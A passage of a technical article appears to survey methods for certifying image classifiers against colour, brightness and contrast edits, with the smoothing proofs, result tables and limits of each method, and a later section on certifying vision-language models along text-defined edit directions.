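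A second reason to split the range is that a single pass which certifies a set of pictures also certifies every mixture of them, as Mohapatra and colleagues prove. A half turn of hue changes the red car to cyan, and averaging the two pixel by pixel gives a grey car. A single pass over the half turn would therefore have to certify the grey car, though no hue shift produces it. In their own example, averaging two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 gives a picture that looks like an 8, which a network should not label 3. Shorter ranges contain pictures that are more alike, so their mixtures interfere less with certification.

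### Certified ranges for hue, saturation and lightness

Mohapatra and colleagues tested small networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The table gives average certified ranges for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a four-layer fully connected network on GTSRB. The pixel-box method allowed a different range for each pixel. The last column shows the average size of the smallest change that fooled the network in a grid search. The table gives hue in degrees, converted from the paper's units, and saturation and lightness on a scale from 0 to 1.

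| Change | Images | Pixel box | Extra layer | Extra layer, split range | Smallest attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | CIFAR-10 | 2.8° | 24° | 108° | 118° |
| Hue | GTSRB | 5.5° | 46° | 139° | 143° |
| Saturation | CIFAR-10 | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Saturation | GTSRB | 0.020 | 0.380 | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Lightness | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Lightness | GTSRB | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

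With splitting, the certified ranges are close to those found by the attacks, so a better proof could extend them only a little. The gap was wider for a six-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10, where the certified hue range was 58 degrees and the range found by the attack was 87.

These averages do not show what share of images are safe from a particular change. An average of 108 degrees means that at most 60% of the images can have a certified range of 180 degrees, which would cover the whole wheel, and the true share could be much lower. The tests also used only one randomly chosen wrong label per image, so the range within which the prediction cannot change to any other label is probably shorter.

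The CIFAR-10 networks were 60% to 70% accurate on ordinary images, much less accurate than the networks in the attack experiments. A wide certified range for hue isn't clearly desirable for traffic signs, because red and blue signs mean different things.

Uniform splitting becomes slow for deeper networks. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen developed VeeP, which chooses the size of each part from the results of earlier ones. Short parts waste time on easy proofs, while long ones take much longer and may fail. VeeP models the range proved per second as

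$$V(\delta)=\alpha\,\delta\,e^{-\beta\delta},$$

which is highest at $\delta=1/\beta$. It estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as it goes, and also predicts how long a part can be before the proof fails.

With a limit of 90 minutes per problem, VeeP on average certified at least 96% of the largest range that could be certified and took 29 minutes. Uniform splitting certified 73% in 62 minutes. The tests covered changes in hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast, with networks as large as ResNets on CIFAR-10 and AlexNet on ImageNet.

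### A majority vote over random colours

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) changes the classifier instead of tracing bounds through the network. Its method, transformation-specific smoothing, edits each picture with many random brightness and contrast settings, classifies every version, and returns the most common label. A small change by the attacker only slightly alters the mix of versions that the classifier labels.

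Take brightness first. The defender draws random shifts from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If the attacker has already added $b$ to every pixel, the total shifts follow the same bell curve, now centred on $b$. Let $p_A$ be the winning label's share of the vote on the original picture. In the worst case, all its votes come from the side of the curve that the attacker moves away from. Its share then falls to

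$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-|b|/\tau\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The label keeps its majority as long as $|b|<\tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\tau=0.4$, the setting Li and colleagues used for brightness on ImageNet, a certificate for shifts of up to 0.4 requires the label to win more than 84.1% of the votes.

Contrast complicates the proof. Li and colleagues write a joint edit as $e^k(x+b)$, which adds $b$ and then multiplies by $e^k$. If the defender applies random settings $\kappa$ and $\beta$ to the attacked picture, the result is

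$$e^{\kappa}\big(e^{k}(x+b)+\beta\big)=e^{k+\kappa}\big(x+b+e^{-k}\beta\big).$$

This is again a single contrast and brightness edit. The attacker has moved the centre of both distributions, as before, but has also multiplied the random brightness shifts by $e^{-k}$, which spreads them out if the attacker lowers the contrast and squeezes them together if the attacker raises it.

The proof handles the two effects in turn. The change of spread can reduce the winning share from $p_A$ to no less than

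$$\tilde p_A = \begin{cases} 2\Phi\big(e^k\,\Phi^{-1}(\tfrac{1+p_A}{2})\big)-1 & k\le 0,\\[2pt] 2-2\Phi\big(e^k\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\tfrac{p_A}{2})\big) & k>0.\end{cases}$$

When the curve spreads out, the worst case is that the winning votes were all near its centre. When it narrows, the worst case is that they were all in the tails. The shift of the centre is then harmless if

$$\sqrt{\Big(\frac{k}{\sigma}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{b}{e^{-k}\tau}\Big)^2} < \Phi^{-1}(\tilde p_A),$$

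where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the random contrast settings.

To certify every setting in a rectangle, Li and colleagues replace $e^{-k}$ in this condition with 1 whenever $k$ is negative. This makes the condition slightly stricter, but they need to check only the largest brightness shift at the lowest and highest contrast. Suppose the label wins 95% of the vote, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 0.6, and $k$ and $b$ can each range from $-0.3$ to $0.3$.

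| Contrast setting | Share after change of spread | Size of shift | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k=-0.3$ (multiply by 0.74) | 85.3% | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| $k=0.3$ (multiply by 1.35) | 93.3% | 0.84 | 1.50 |

Both shifts are within their limits, so no combination in the rectangle can change the label.

### Certified accuracy for brightness and contrast

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 test images per dataset. They used a seven-layer convolutional network for MNIST (handwritten digits), a 110-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. "±40%" for brightness means adding or subtracting up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the lowest accuracy under their attacks.

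| Images | Range | Clean | Certified | Under attack | Ordinary model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness ±50% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness ±40% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | Brightness ±40% | 72.2% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| MNIST | Brightness and contrast ±50% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 86.8% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
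| ImageNet | Brightness and contrast ±40% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

Smoothing lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy on clean images by only 2.2 points, from 74.4% to 72.2%. Under the combined attack, the unsmoothed network got every image wrong, while the smoothed one is certified to label at least 61.4% correctly.

Li and colleagues' results are partly due to training. They trained the networks on randomly edited images and rewarded them for giving the same answer to different versions of an image. An older method, DeepG, certified none of the CIFAR-10 images for brightness and contrast changes of ±30%, but Li and colleagues ran it on the networks supplied with its code. The comparison therefore reflects differences in the networks and their training as well as in the quality of the proof.

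More random variation can extend the certificate but makes clean images harder to classify. For contrast changes of ±40% on ImageNet, raising the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy from 58.4% to 65.0% and reduced clean accuracy from 72.8% to 68.6%. Certification is also slow, taking an average of 45 seconds per ImageNet photograph for brightness alone and more than five minutes for brightness with contrast.

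Li and colleagues did not certify hue, but their argument should extend to it, because two hue shifts in a row amount to a single shift. If the defender drew hues evenly from the whole wheel, an attacker's shift would not alter the mix of versions, so the ideal vote could not change. This would lose colour information, as averaging over a few hues does.

### Clipping, rounding and combined edits

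An ordinary image cannot store values below 0 or above 1, so an editor clips them. Semantify-NN includes this step, but transformation-specific smoothing does not. In the two-pixel example, adding 0.5 gives 1.1 and 0.8 and leaves the margin at 0.3. Clipping lowers the 1.1 to 1 and the margin to 0.2. With shifts of up to 0.4, clipping would remove detail from many skies and white walls. Li and colleagues' guarantee does not apply to the clipped picture. They suggest treating the clipping limits as two more parameters but did not test this.

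Neither method models the rounding when a program saves an image. Rounding changes each value by at most 0.5/255, but over a whole CIFAR-10 image these changes can add up to an L2 distance of 0.11. Li and colleagues certify rotation and brightness together with arbitrary pixel changes, but only for pixel changes up to a distance of 0.05.

Certifying a classifier against two edits separately doesn't certify it against both together. Mohapatra and colleagues certified hue and saturation changes one at a time, but the hue-shift attack changes both. The attack also uses HSV, where changing saturation keeps the largest RGB value fixed, while the certificates use HSL, where it keeps the midpoint between the largest and smallest values fixed. The hue certificates therefore cover the attack's first trial, which doesn't change saturation, but not the rest of its search.

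Combining more edits lowers certified accuracy quickly. Li and colleagues certified 32.8% of ImageNet images against brightness and contrast changes of ±20% together with blurring and shifts of up to 10 pixels.

The two guarantees also differ in certainty. Semantify-NN gives a proof about the original network, while transformation-specific smoothing gives a guarantee about the vote and must estimate $p_A$ from a sample. Li and colleagues used 100,000 random versions of each picture and a lower bound with 99.9% confidence, so sampling error has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate for a given image. The guarantee is for an ideal vote over all possible settings, so a system that samples fewer versions in everyday use could occasionally return a different label.

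### Why other edits are harder to certify

Region recolouring has a formula but needs more parameters than a hue shift. If an attacker can shift two colour coordinates in each of four regions, dividing each of the eight ranges into ten parts gives 100 million combinations to verify, compared with ten for hue alone.

Smoothing does not have to check each combination, but certification still gets harder as parameters are added. For independent parameters that add up, the total shift is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. If all eight can move by one standard deviation, the total is $\sqrt{8}\approx 2.83$ standard deviations, and the label must win 99.8% of the vote instead of the 84.1% needed for one parameter. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the confidence bound allows a total of only about 3.8, which is enough for 14 such parameters, while ReColorAdv has 49,152. A certificate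 for ColorFool would also have to hold the borders between regions fixed or cover mistakes by the network that draws them.

Texture transfer lacks a suitable set of permitted pictures for a certificate to cover. tAdv relies on early stopping to keep its pictures plausible, and no formula defines how much leopard fur on a car is acceptable. A certificate for every picture the attack could reach would have to cover pictures in which the car is no longer visible.

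An attribute edit may need only one or two numbers, but a generator turns those numbers into a picture, so the proof must cover the generator as well as the classifier. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) calculates probabilistic bounds for such edits. In one test, adding a moustache to a face could affect a network's detection of "no beard", although the two attributes are supposed to be independent.

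*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) requires each edit to follow one direction in the generator's internal code and to change the picture continuously. It notes that generators rarely meet these conditions without modification. Even when they do, the certificate covers only pictures the generator produces. If an edit adds a moustache, a real photograph of the same person with a moustache could fall outside the certificate.

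The same difficulty arises when a network approximates a complicated edit. *GSmooth* (2022) trains a surrogate network to imitate effects such as zoom blur and proves its bound for the surrogate, so any guarantee about the real effect depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

### Certificates since 2025

Recent work extends these methods to driving and to vision-language models. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies networks that steer from camera images, using data with brightness raised or lowered by up to 50%. Each check took less than a second.

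In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) define edits with written descriptions, which removes the need to train a generator for each one. They work with models that turn pictures and text into embeddings of length 1 and choose the label whose text embedding is closest to the picture's.

The user supplies two descriptions, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their embeddings define a plane. Yang and colleagues split the picture's embedding $z$ into a part in that plane, of length $r$, and a remainder $z_\perp$. They then rotate the first part and leave the second alone:

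$$\gamma(\varphi)=r(\cos\varphi\; e_1+\sin\varphi\; e_2)+z_\perp .$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and $\varphi$ sets the strength of the edit. The score for a label with text embedding $u_c$ is

$$\langle\gamma(\varphi),u_c\rangle = r\cos\varphi\,\langle e_1,u_c\rangle+r\sin\varphi\,\langle e_2,u_c\rangle+\langle z_\perp,u_c\rangle .$$

The difference between two labels' scores is a wave plus a constant, so it crosses zero at most twice in a full turn, unless the scores are always equal. A program can calculate the crossing points directly, without loose bounds or random sampling. In Yang and colleagues' example, the label stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

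This certificate covers only the comparison of embeddings, not the network that produces them from pictures. A user could describe a red car and a green car, but the embedding of a photograph of the repainted car might lie off the certified path. Yang and colleagues report experimental evidence that their paths match the intended changes in generated and real images, but the proof does not rule out an error on the repainted car.
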